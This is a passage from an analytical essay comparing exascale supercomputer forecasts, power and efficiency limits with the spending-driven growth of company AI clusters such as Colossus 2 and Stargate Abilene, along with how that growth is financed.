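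By 2013 he had technical reasons too. In TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*, he said it was wrong to extend the list's straight trend line for another decade, because power now limited the design of every large machine. He added that he would rather lose the bet. He won it because Summit, which still led the list in November 2019, ran at 148.6 petaflop/s (Getov, 2020, *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?*), about a seventh of the speed Lippert needed.

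The best forecast came from an interview with Simon and Jack Dongarra, which The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* (2013) summed up as no exascale machine for at least eight years, or 2021 at the earliest. Official plans were shifting toward a similar date. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing*, a 2013 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, placed the Energy Department's initiative in "the 2020 time frame".

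### Twenty megawatts and $200 million

Kogge's group limited the computing hardware to 20 megawatts and 500 racks. They set the power limit somewhat above what the largest machines of the day used, but low enough that owners other than a few national defence sites could run such a machine. They mostly ignored cost.

*Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* (Shalf, Dosanjh and Morrison, 2011) gave the Energy Department's planning limits for an exascale machine as a purchase price under $200 million, less than 20 megawatts of power, and delivery in 2018. It estimated that a megawatt cost $1 million a year even with the cheapest American electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity comes to about $440,000, and the rest pays for cooling and distribution. Running a 20-megawatt machine for five years would therefore cost $100 million, half the limit on the purchase price. A 67-megawatt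 machine would cost $335 million over the same period, well above that limit. Shalf and colleagues wrote that the power limit could be moved, "but at great cost and design risk".

In a passage from *Exascale Research* (2011) reproduced in insideHPC's *New Whitepaper* (2011), Snir, Gropp and Kogge considered ignoring the power limit and building machines of 500 megawatts to 1 gigawatt that covered tens of football fields. They doubted that even this would work, because such large machines would keep breaking down. IBM's Blue Gene computers had about 0.001 failures per processor socket per year, and at that rate a machine with a million sockets would have a failure every nine hours. Thomas Sterling, the co-inventor of Beowulf clusters, told Scientific Computing that unlimited power would not help without programs that could keep so many processors busy. Companies have since built AI clusters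 of about 300 megawatts, so size was less of a barrier than these researchers feared, at least for training AI models.

### The efficiency that the limits required

One exaflop/s from 20 megawatts is 50 gigaflop/s per watt, or 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The table compares this with the efficiency machines achieved on LINPACK, based on speeds and power from the TOP500 lists.

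| Machine | Year | Accelerators | Speed, petaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 2008 | No | 1.06 | 6.95 | 0.15 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | Yes | 1.03 | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| K computer | 2011 | No | 10.5 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Titan | 2012 | Yes | 17.6 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Summit | 2018 | Yes | 122 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | No | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| Frontier | 2022 | Yes | 1,102 | 21.1 | 52.2 |
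| Aurora | 2024 | Yes | 1,012 | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | Yes | 1,742 | 29.6 | 58.9 |
| LineShine | 2026 | No | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |

In 2008 the target was 114 times Roadrunner's efficiency and about 330 times Jaguar's. An exaflop/s machine with Roadrunner's efficiency would have drawn 2.3 gigawatts. Kogge's group's best design needed 67 megawatts, or about 15 gigaflop/s per watt, and it assumed processors, connections and memory chips that nobody had tried commercially at scale. DARPA's next goal, a petaflop/s in a rack that drew 57 kilowatts, was only slightly stricter, since a thousand such racks would draw 57 megawatts.

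Memory access was a harder problem than arithmetic. Shalf and colleagues expected the energy of a floating-point operation to fall to about 10.6 picojoules by 2018, roughly half the budget for each operation. Fetching its operands from main memory would still take about 1,000 picojoules, as much as the budget for 50 operations. LINPACK can tolerate this because it performs about 170 operations for each number moved, so memory access adds only about 6 picojoules to each operation.

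Most scientific programs reuse numbers far less than LINPACK does. Shalf and colleagues calculated that a machine able to read even 0.2 bytes from memory per operation would need more than 70 megawatts for memory alone if memory chips followed the industry's roadmap. Without better memory, designers would have to go below 0.02 bytes per operation to stay within the 20-megawatt limit. HPCG reads about six bytes per operation. The power limit therefore pushed designers towards machines that would do well on LINPACK, the test for whether they had reached exascale.

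### What closed the gap

Frontier met the efficiency target almost exactly. It drew 21.1 megawatts, slightly over the limit, but ran slightly faster than one exaflop/s, so it used 19.1 megawatts per exaflop/s.

Exascale machines became efficient enough mainly because efficiency kept growing at about its past rate for long enough. Kogge's group found that energy efficiency had grown 1.44x a year. Starting from Roadrunner in 2008, that rate reaches 50 gigaflop/s per watt in 2021. The actual rate from Roadrunner to Frontier was 1.41x. A reader of the group's study could therefore have made a good forecast by extrapolating efficiency instead of speed. The group's members had reason to distrust the trend because chip voltages had stopped falling, and they thought power would be 10 to 100 times too high in 2015 even if the trend held.

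Doubts about reaching exascale lasted almost until the machines were delivered. In February 2020, Getov wrote that a realistic path from Summit to exascale required ten times Summit's energy efficiency. By the table's figures, it required 3.6 times.

Frontier drew nine times as much power as Roadrunner, which accounts for 31 percent of the growth in LINPACK speed between the two machines, measured on a logarithmic scale. The old power limit mattered less once engineers had reached exascale, and Aurora, El Capitan and LineShine all exceed it by about 50 percent or more.

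The machines exceeded the price limit earlier. The planned $200 million is about $280 million in 2023 dollars, and Frontier cost $625 million. The Next Platform reports that both Frontier and El Capitan went 20 percent over their original budgets, which were already far above the planners' limit. At Frontier's price per unit of speed, $280 million would have bought half an exaflop/s in 2022, and at El Capitan's, 0.84 exaflop/s in 2024. Under the 2010 price limit, the first exascale machine might have arrived in 2025.

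The programme's name may have made it harder to settle for less than an exaflop/s. Simon recalled that the head of the department's science office had chosen "exascale" because Congress would understand it. Simon thought the name was a mistake because it would make the programme look like a failure without an exaflop/s machine, however good its science.

### Accelerators as a one-time gain

An ordinary processor core is built to finish one sequence of instructions quickly, and it spends much of its energy fetching and scheduling those instructions. A GPU has many simpler cores that share this overhead by applying the same instruction to many numbers. Dally estimated that systems with GPUs were three to five times as energy-efficient as systems without them. Roadrunner and Jaguar had nearly the same speed in the same year, and Roadrunner, which used accelerators adapted from a games-console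 chip, was 2.9 times as efficient, close to the low end of his estimate.

A buyer can make that switch only once. Simon argued in 2013 that the recent rise in efficiency was "really a one-time gain" from accelerators and simpler cores, and that without new technology the field was "maxed out". He was right about the date but mostly wrong about efficiency. Titan already had GPUs in 2012, and efficiency still rose 24-fold from Titan to Frontier, or 1.40x a year. (His figure of one to two megawatts per petaflop/s for the most efficient system was true of the K computer, but Titan needed less than half a megawatt.) From Jaguar to Frontier, efficiency rose about 340-fold, and the factor of 2.9 from the switch accounts for less than a fifth of that in logarithms. The rest came from better chips and better designs. In 2014, Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia still needed a more than 20-fold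 improvement, which they planned to get from a combination of chip design, circuits and manufacturing.

Machines without accelerators eventually matched the efficiency of earlier GPU machines. Fugaku matched Summit two years later, and LineShine matched Frontier after four. GPUs therefore gave an efficiency lead of two to four years.

Simon's warning fits the years after Frontier better. El Capitan is only 13 percent more efficient than Frontier, and the most efficient machine of any size on the 2026 list reaches 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* (The Next Platform, 2019) predicted that any surge would last for one or two waves of exascale machines, because none of the new technologies would bring back Dennard scaling. Chipmakers have also turned to AI customers, who have little use for 64-bit arithmetic.

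Another jump may come from the low-precision circuits that those customers pay for. The Next Platform points to the Ozaki method, which splits each 64-bit number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on 8-bit units and adds up the results. With seven pieces per number, a multiplication takes 49 small products, or 28 if the software skips those too small to matter. The method is faster only on chips whose 8-bit units are more than about 28 times as fast as their 64-bit ones. It does not speed up programs limited by memory access, and it too would be a one-time gain.

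### Aurora's redesigns

Simon compared the choice of processor to betting on a lane in a swimming race. A laboratory that chose too early or picked the wrong processor would force its users to rewrite their programs. Argonne was unlucky with Aurora, whose first design relied on Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor with many simple cores. Intel cancelled the version Aurora needed, and Argonne switched to GPUs. The machine was first planned for 2018 at 180 petaflop/s, then for 2021 at one exaflop/s, and finally reached nearly two exaflop/s in 2023.

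The delivery date of Argonne's machine slipped by five years while its planned speed rose 11-fold, or 1.62x a year. Other flagships improved about as fast, so the machine was not out of date when it arrived. The first design would have been close to Summit in speed, and the final one has a higher peak than Frontier. The delay is therefore almost invisible on a chart of delivered machines.

At peak speed, the final Aurora can do as many operations in five and a half months as a 180-petaflop/s machine could have done from 2018 to 2023. The delay therefore lost little raw computing, but researchers who needed answers in 2019 had to get them elsewhere. Despite its bigger specification, Aurora is also less efficient than Frontier, needing nearly twice as much power for a slightly lower LINPACK speed.

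### A slowly rising budget and a growing delay

In 2023 dollars, Frontier cost $625 million, 3.7 times Roadrunner's corrected price of $170 million. Spending therefore grew 1.10x a year and accounts for 18 percent of the growth in peak speed between the two machines. The Next Platform's price of $140 million for Roadrunner, which is almost certainly in 2018 dollars, would make the increase 4.5-fold and the share 21 percent. At the average rate at which price-performance improved over those 14 years, the extra money brought Frontier forward by about three years, or nearly four with the uncorrected price. At the slower rate since 2018, it brought the machine forward by more than four years. A budget of this size can bring a milestone forward by a few years, but the date still depends mainly on engineering progress. If efficiency stays at 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt, a ten-exaflop/s machine will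 need 136 megawatts. At the planners' old rate of $1 million per megawatt-year, that power would cost $136 million a year, about two thirds of the $200 million they had meant to pay for a whole computer.

Three years is arguably a small error. Few ten-year technology forecasts do as well, and a laboratory that planned its building and software for 2019 could still use both in 2022. The old trend was useful for anyone who only needed to know roughly when an exaflop/s machine would exist.

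The delay has kept growing. If the top speed had risen a thousandfold every 11 years from Roadrunner on, it would have reached LineShine's speed in 2020. LineShine came almost six years later than that, whereas Frontier had come three years late. The speed projected by the trend was six times too high when Frontier appeared and 38 times too high by June 2026. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and draws twice the power.

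## AI clusters from Summit to Colossus 2

A dollar of hardware has improved hardly faster for AI companies than for government laboratories. From Summit to El Capitan, price-performance grew 1.34x a year in 64-bit arithmetic. In the leading AI clusters of 2019 to 2025 it grew 1.36x a year in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Pilz and colleagues. Yet the speed of those clusters grew 2.54x a year, because the hardware cost of a leading cluster grew 1.92x a year. Spending's share of the growth is therefore

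log(1.92) ÷ log(2.54) = 0.70

or 70 percent, about twice its share from Summit to El Capitan and more than six times its share since the Cray-1A. Larger numbers of chips account for 50 percent and higher prices per chip for the other 20. (Price-performance comes to 33 percent instead of 30 because the researchers fitted each trend separately.) Without the extra money, a leading cluster's speed would have grown slightly more slowly than the TOP500 total has since 2018.

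### The dataset

No public list of AI clusters existed, so Pilz and colleagues built one. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" over successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They added machines from the TOP500 and from reports of large training runs. A cluster qualified if it was on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the speed of the fastest one at the time. About 500 clusters qualified, but the growth rates are based on only the 57 that ranked in the top ten when they began operating.

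The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster capacity, and its coverage varies by company and chip. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, but 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It also includes fewer than 4 percent of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. The dataset can therefore miss the fastest cluster. Its fastest in June 2024 was Meta's, with 24,576 H100s, but a later list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, begins that August with a Google site as fast as 80,000 H100s.

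Gaps in the cluster data and errors in the cost estimates bias the growth rate only if they grow or shrink over time. Each cost estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. If the estimates were right in 2019 but had drifted to three times the true cost by 2025, real spending would have grown 1.6x a year, and its share of the growth would be 51 percent. So only an extreme drift would overturn the conclusion that spending accounted for most of the growth. The adjustment for inflation matters less. Pilz and colleagues used a price index for data processing and hosting. Even if that index had not risen at all, adjusting for consumer prices instead would lower spending's share only to about 66 percent.

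The result could also have been inflated because government laboratories, which got large discounts, owned most of the early leaders, while companies owned most of the later ones. But among company clusters alone, cost grew 2.06x a year and speed 2.69x, which makes spending's share 73 percent. Among the leading public machines, cost grew 1.34x a year and 8-bit speed 1.79x, which makes the share about half, with a wide margin of error.

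### From Summit to Colossus

A footnote in the study by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's 16-bit speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. Summit has 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The study's table has this figure, and the TOP500 organisers quoted a similar one, 3.3 exaops, in 2018. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, but the footnote's figure would make it less than six times as fast.

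The performance record grew 57-fold between January 2019, when Summit held it, and March 2025. That is only 1.9x a year, well below the 2.5x trend for clusters entering the top ten. The trend line starts far below the record because many clusters that entered the top ten in 2019 and 2020 were much smaller than Summit. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 above their trend and were unsure whether they had missed others from those years.

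Spending accounts for even more of the growth in the record. Summit cost $200 million, or about $250 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, 28 times as much, which puts spending's share at 82 percent. Some of the increase reflects Summit's unusually low price. If a commercial buyer would have paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for it, the share falls to between 65 and 72 percent, close to the share for the whole top ten.

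The largest step came at the end. Colossus was eight times as fast as the Meta cluster that had led the dataset nine months earlier, and it cost nearly eight times as much ($7 billion compared with $900 million). Both used chips of the same generation, so xAI got its lead almost entirely by buying more of them.

### From clusters to training runs

The clusters' growth of 2.54x a year, multiplied by the 1.4x annual growth in the length of training runs, gives 3.6x a year, which is less than the 4.2x annual growth in training compute (90 percent interval 3.6x to 4.9x). The difference comes from which clusters and arithmetic the calculation uses.

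| Change to the calculation | Annual factor | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the leading clusters, 16-bit | 2.54x | 2.54x |
| Count only company clusters | 1.06x | 2.69x |
| Use each chip's fastest precision from 32 to 8 bits | 1.12x | 3.00x |
| Add longer training runs | 1.40x | 4.20x |

Companies carried out nearly all the largest training runs, so their clusters are the right ones to count. Reaching the 5x a year that researchers sometimes quote would require a further factor of 1.19x. Utilisation rose 18 percent a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3, which could account for that factor, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and 5x is slightly above the interval for measured growth.

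The same data divide the 4.2x into four sources.

| Source of growth in training compute | Annual factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending | 2.05x | 50% |
| Price-performance at 16 bits | 1.33x | 20% |
| Lower precision | 1.11x | 7% |
| Longer training runs | 1.40x | 23% |

Epoch AI measured run lengths for 38 of the largest language models since 2020, and it attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. That share looks too high, because it would be 32 percent even if run lengths grew 1.5x a year, the top of Epoch's range, and training compute grew only 3.6x a year.

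A longer run also costs more because it occupies chips that could do other work. If the cost of a run includes the time it uses, spending per run grows by 2.05 × 1.4, or 2.9x a year, and spending's share rises from 50 to 73 percent. Pilz and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 2.4x a year for the whole cost of training, including staff, which gives a share of 61 percent. The higher shares are the right ones for the cost of making a model, since the 50 percent figure counts only the price of the machine.

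### The gain from lower precision

An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. That doubling, spread over the dataset's six years, equals growth of 1.12x a year, almost exactly the difference between the 16-bit trend for company clusters and the trend at each chip's fastest precision.

Each switch to lower precision raises price-performance only once. Price-performance in all the leading clusters grew 1.51x a year when Pilz and colleagues used the fastest precision each chip supports, but 1.36x with precision fixed at 16 bits and 1.37x at 8 bits. The lasting rate is therefore about 1.36x. Over ten years, 1.51x a year would multiply price-performance by 62, and 1.36x by 22. An analyst who extends the higher rate assumes that developers will keep halving the number of bits.

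Even the 7 percent share for lower precision may be too high for the years it covers. Developers rarely report the precision they train in, and Pilz and colleagues could not determine when 8-bit training became common. A chip that supports 8-bit arithmetic adds to the trend as soon as it is installed, even if no one uses it for 8-bit training.

### What AI chips have delivered per dollar since 2023

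In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought 49 percent more performance each year since the start of 2023. The 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent. The estimate weights 24 types of chip by their sales, so it reflects the chips people bought rather than the best chip available.

Nearly all the improvement came after mid-2024. Until then, performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year, because most spending went to one chip, the H100, whose price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to just $28,000 in 2024. Chinese customers were also buying the H20, a restricted version with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Then Nvidia began to ship its Blackwell generation. The two main products, the GB200 and GB300, rose from 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later, and performance per dollar roughly doubled.

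Because the pace was uneven, the 49 percent figure depends on how it is calculated. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three quarter years, or 1.40x a year. From the 2023 average to the 2025 average, it rose 1.53x a year. The rate is similar over a longer period. The GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 of 2016, or about 1.5x a year over nine years, although part of that gain came from special circuits for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia added after the P100.

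Epoch AI's quarterly figures also show how much of the growth in computing power sold came from higher spending. The spending amounts are in 2025 dollars and cover only chips.

| | Spending rose by a factor of | Performance per dollar rose by a factor of | Computing sold rose by a factor of | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 ($39 billion to $120 billion) | 1.23 | 3.8 | 85% |
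| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 ($120 billion to $196 billion) | 1.91 | 3.1 | 43% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0 | 2.35 | 11.9 | 65% |

Higher spending was therefore not the main source of growth in 2025, although buyers spent $76 billion more than the year before. A single year is a poor guide because it can fall entirely within a change of chip generation or entirely between two such changes. Over both years, spending's share of growth is close to the 70 percent for leading clusters.

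The estimate mostly leaves out the gain from lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Some of the gain is still counted. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the same 8-bit speed for 110,000 GB200s as for 110,000 GB300s, yet the GB300 scores a third higher on performance per dollar. Unless the GB300 is cheaper, the difference must come from a lower precision, presumably 4 bits, which few developers are known to use for training. If the GB300 were no better value than the GB200, performance per dollar would have risen 1.33x a year from the first quarter to the last instead of 1.40x. That is within the range Pilz and colleagues found for whole clusters.

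### Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Google and Amazon design their own chips and have other firms make them, so Epoch AI counts only what the manufacturers charge. If Nvidia sold a chip for $40,000 and Google could get an identical one from a manufacturer for $12,000, Google would appear to get 3.3 times as much performance per dollar with no better technology. On the actual figures, the TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, and an unknown part of this difference comes from Nvidia's margin. A company that rents TPUs from Google pays a margin to Google.

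A constant margin would lower the level of price-performance without changing its growth rate. A rising margin would hide some of the technical progress and make spending seem to account for more of the growth than it did. This may have happened in the leading clusters, where the cost per chip grew 1.2x a year, but the data don't show whether the cause was higher profits or chips that cost more to make. A falling margin would have the opposite effect. If Nvidia cut the price of a chip from $40,000 to $20,000, there would be a one-time doubling in performance per dollar.

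So far, the shift to in-house chips has raised average performance per dollar only slightly. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for 5 percent of spending and 11 percent of performance. Without them, performance per dollar would have risen 2.4-fold since early 2023 instead of 2.5-fold.

### Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene

SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, built Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the same city as Colossus. The number of chips comes from a stock-market filing, and Epoch AI dated each stage from satellite images of the cooling equipment. The first 110,000 chips, all GB200s, were running by October 2025. Another 110,000 chips, all GB300s, were running by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s by June. Each chip has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the 440,000 chips match the speed of 1.11 million H100s. That is between five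 and six times the speed of Colossus in March 2025, with 2.2 times as many chips.

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, has eight buildings with about 50,000 chips each. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building was fully operating in September 2025, and Oracle said a year later that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started by November 2026, which would bring the site to the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, but Oracle had given no date for them. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts and then moved that capacity elsewhere.

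The size of Colossus 2 in late 2026 is less certain. The November ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still lists 946 megawatts for its computing hardware, the same as in June, but another Epoch AI page lists 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.48 million H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime*, Elon Musk said 550,000 chips were working there by 25 September. Those chips would equal about 1.4 million H100s. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, cautioned that it was unclear how much of SpaceX's installed capacity in the area was running.

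Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in June 2026 and Abilene's at $31.2 billion. Both come to about $38 million per megawatt, and so do the estimates for Colossus and for Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, although the four sites use different chips. Because the estimates follow power so closely, they can't show whether one chip is better value than another.

Chip prices give a separate estimate of the cost of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 costs about $37,000, and this estimate assumes that a GB300 costs the same. It also assumes, as in the study by Pilz and colleagues, that servers, networking and discounts bring the total to 1.7 times the price of the bare chips. On these assumptions, the hardware cost about $28 billion. Buildings and power supply add $11 billion, for a total of $39 billion, about 10 percent above the published figure.

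| Cluster | Date | AI chips | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | Hardware cost in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2018 | 27,648 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | $250 million |
| Meta's 2024 cluster | June 2024 | 24,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | $900 million |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | $7 billion to $10 billion |
| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 440,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | about $28 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 403,000 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | about $26 billion |

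Colossus has two cost estimates because Epoch AI's later chip prices are higher than those used for the $7 billion estimate. At the later prices, Colossus cost almost $10 billion, so hardware spending rose 2.8-fold from Colossus to Colossus 2 and accounts for 61 percent of the growth in speed. The share would be a little higher if GB300s cost more than GB200s. Using the published figures of $7 billion for Colossus and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 would raise the share to 95 percent, but only because the Colossus 2 figure includes buildings and the Colossus figure doesn't.

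From Summit to Colossus 2, speed rose about 320-fold and hardware cost about 110-fold. Higher spending accounts for 82 percent of the growth in speed, or 70 to 75 percent if Summit's price is raised to a commercial level.

The record speed for a single site has grown faster since 2024 than the speed of the leading clusters did before. From only ten data points, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.3x a year since August 2024, with a range of 2.3x to 5.1x once it allows for errors in the data. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More power therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in speed, and more efficient chips for the rest.

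The ranking of these clusters depends on the measure used. New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, led the November ranking with 1,037 megawatts, but its chips have the computing power of only 818,000 H100s, less than those at Colossus 2 or Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts its cost at $39.3 billion, the highest of the three. The true cost is probably much lower, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there and pays no Nvidia margin on them.

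The largest site may also not be the largest training cluster. SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, so no single training run is likely to use all of its 440,000 chips.

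## Who pays: government supercomputers and company AI clusters

Colossus 2's hardware cost about $28 billion, nearly fifty times the price of El Capitan. That is more than three times the fiscal 2025 budget of the US Energy Department's Office of Science, which paid for Frontier and Aurora. The office's budget that year was $8.24 billion, according to The Next Platform, and it also has to cover particle accelerators and research grants. Companies could afford Colossus 2 because they set their budgets differently.

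### Appropriations and revenue forecasts

Legislators approve an appropriation, and a government laboratory buys the fastest machine it allows. The research done on the machine, however good, doesn't bring in money for the next one, so the laboratory asks for another appropriation some years later. The money often has to cover more than the computer. The Texas Advanced Computing Center has $457 million for its next machine, Horizon, but The Next Platform estimates that only about $200 million will go on the machine itself. The rest pays for altering a commercial data centre and for space, power and cooling.

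A company's budget for a cluster starts with a revenue forecast. If managers expect the cluster to earn more than it costs, they can justify almost any size and pay for it with money from customers, shareholders or lenders. The budget can grow as fast as those sources do, but it can also shrink within months if sales disappoint or the share price falls.

### Public and private shares

Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI clusters in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 percent. Governments kept buying, but their leading systems grew 1.9x a year while the leading company systems grew 2.7x. Over six years, those rates give a 47-fold increase for the public systems and a 390-fold increase for the company ones.

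Bigger budgets account for the whole gap, given how much faster companies' hardware costs grew (2.06x a year against 1.34x).

The true company share in 2025 may have been higher than 80 percent, because companies often keep details of their machines secret, while public laboratories tend to publish them. Pilz and colleagues still believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They also caution that many clusters are available remotely, so the owner and user may be different organisations.

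### Capital spending and AI revenue

Most of the money for AI clusters passes through four companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their combined capital spending, which goes to buildings and long-lasting equipment, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier. In January the companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion.

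The two largest independent AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic published its accounts when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites an anonymous source for the quarterly revenue and warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently.

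| | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large technology companies | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | Quarterly reports, unaudited |
| Four large technology companies | Capital spending, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Prospectus, presumably unaudited |
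| Anthropic | Annualised revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion | Company estimate, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Leak, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, November 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report, unaudited |
| Office of Science | Budget, fiscal 2025 | $8.24 billion | Appropriation |

US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. Annualised revenue is the least reliable measure, because it projects recent sales over the next twelve months. The annualised figures come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

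The four companies spend the equivalent of the Office of Science's yearly budget in less than four days. Their capital spending is about eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison overstates the gap because much of the equipment runs advertising, online shops and other customers' programs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two developers used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips, weighted by speed, at the end of 2025.

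The cash from the four companies' own operations is a tighter limit. In the first nine months of 2025, they put 64 percent of it into capital spending. In the same months of 2026, they put in nearly all of it, $496.7 billion of $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. (Fitzgerald's total for capital spending is slightly higher, over $515 billion.) Capital spending had grown 93 percent over the year, and cash from operations 24 percent. If that cash keeps growing 24 percent a year, capital spending can't grow faster for long without outside money or savings.

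Alphabet and Meta have freed money for data centres by stopping share buybacks. They spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, so they cannot free any more money by cutting buybacks further.

### What a $50 billion cluster must earn

Suppose a cluster costs $50 billion, including its buildings and power supply, lasts five years and is then worth nothing. The investors want 10 percent a year on their money. At about $38 million per megawatt, the cluster draws 1.3 gigawatts, so electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs roughly $0.7 billion a year. Repairs, staff and other running costs bring this to an assumed $2 billion. The rent the owner has to charge is

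yearly rent = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) + running costs

where *r* is the return and *n* the number of years. The first term comes to $13.2 billion, so the rent is $15.2 billion a year, or $76 billion over the cluster's life.

An AI developer that rents the whole cluster needs much more revenue than this, because it also has to pay researchers and sales staff. Financial Express reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion in revenue, and came close to breaking even on its operations. At the same ratio, a developer would need $27.6 billion in revenue a year to afford the rent.

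| Assumptions | Rent per year | Developer's revenue per year | Developer's revenue over the cluster's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, 10 percent return | $15.2 billion | $27.6 billion | $138 billion |
| Five years, 6 percent return | $13.9 billion | $25.2 billion | $126 billion |
| Five years, 15 percent return | $16.9 billion | $30.8 billion | $154 billion |
| Three years, 10 percent return | $22.1 billion | $40.2 billion | $121 billion |
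| Five years, 10 percent return, rent falls 26 percent a year | $24.2 billion, falling to $7.1 billion | $44.1 billion, falling to $12.9 billion | $131 billion |

The rows have similar totals but very different timing. The last row is the most realistic if chips are plentiful. When price-performance grows 1.36x a year, the same computing costs 26 percent less to buy each year, and owners of old chips have to cut the rent they charge to match. The cluster then has to earn a third of its lifetime rent in the first year, so a one-year delay in finding customers does far more damage than it would to an office building.

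Chips were scarce in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus and part of Colossus 2. That is about the rent needed on the $50 billion cluster, though Colossus's hardware cost only $7 billion to $10 billion. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. Owners who can charge this much recover their money quickly, but only until new supply arrives.

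On the assumptions in the first row, the four companies' capital spending for 2026 alone would have to bring in about $220 billion a year for five years. At Anthropic's ratio, the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for $72 billion of computing a year. The rest has to come from other customers and the four companies' own businesses. The $220 billion is probably too high, because some of the spending is on buildings that will outlast the chips and on things unrelated to AI.

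### Selling shares and borrowing

Selling shares can increase a company's budget long before its revenue does. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in its listing at $83 each, a small part of them from its founders. Including another $26 billion from shares sold privately, the company itself raised roughly $118 billion before fees, equal to 14 years of the Office of Science's budget.

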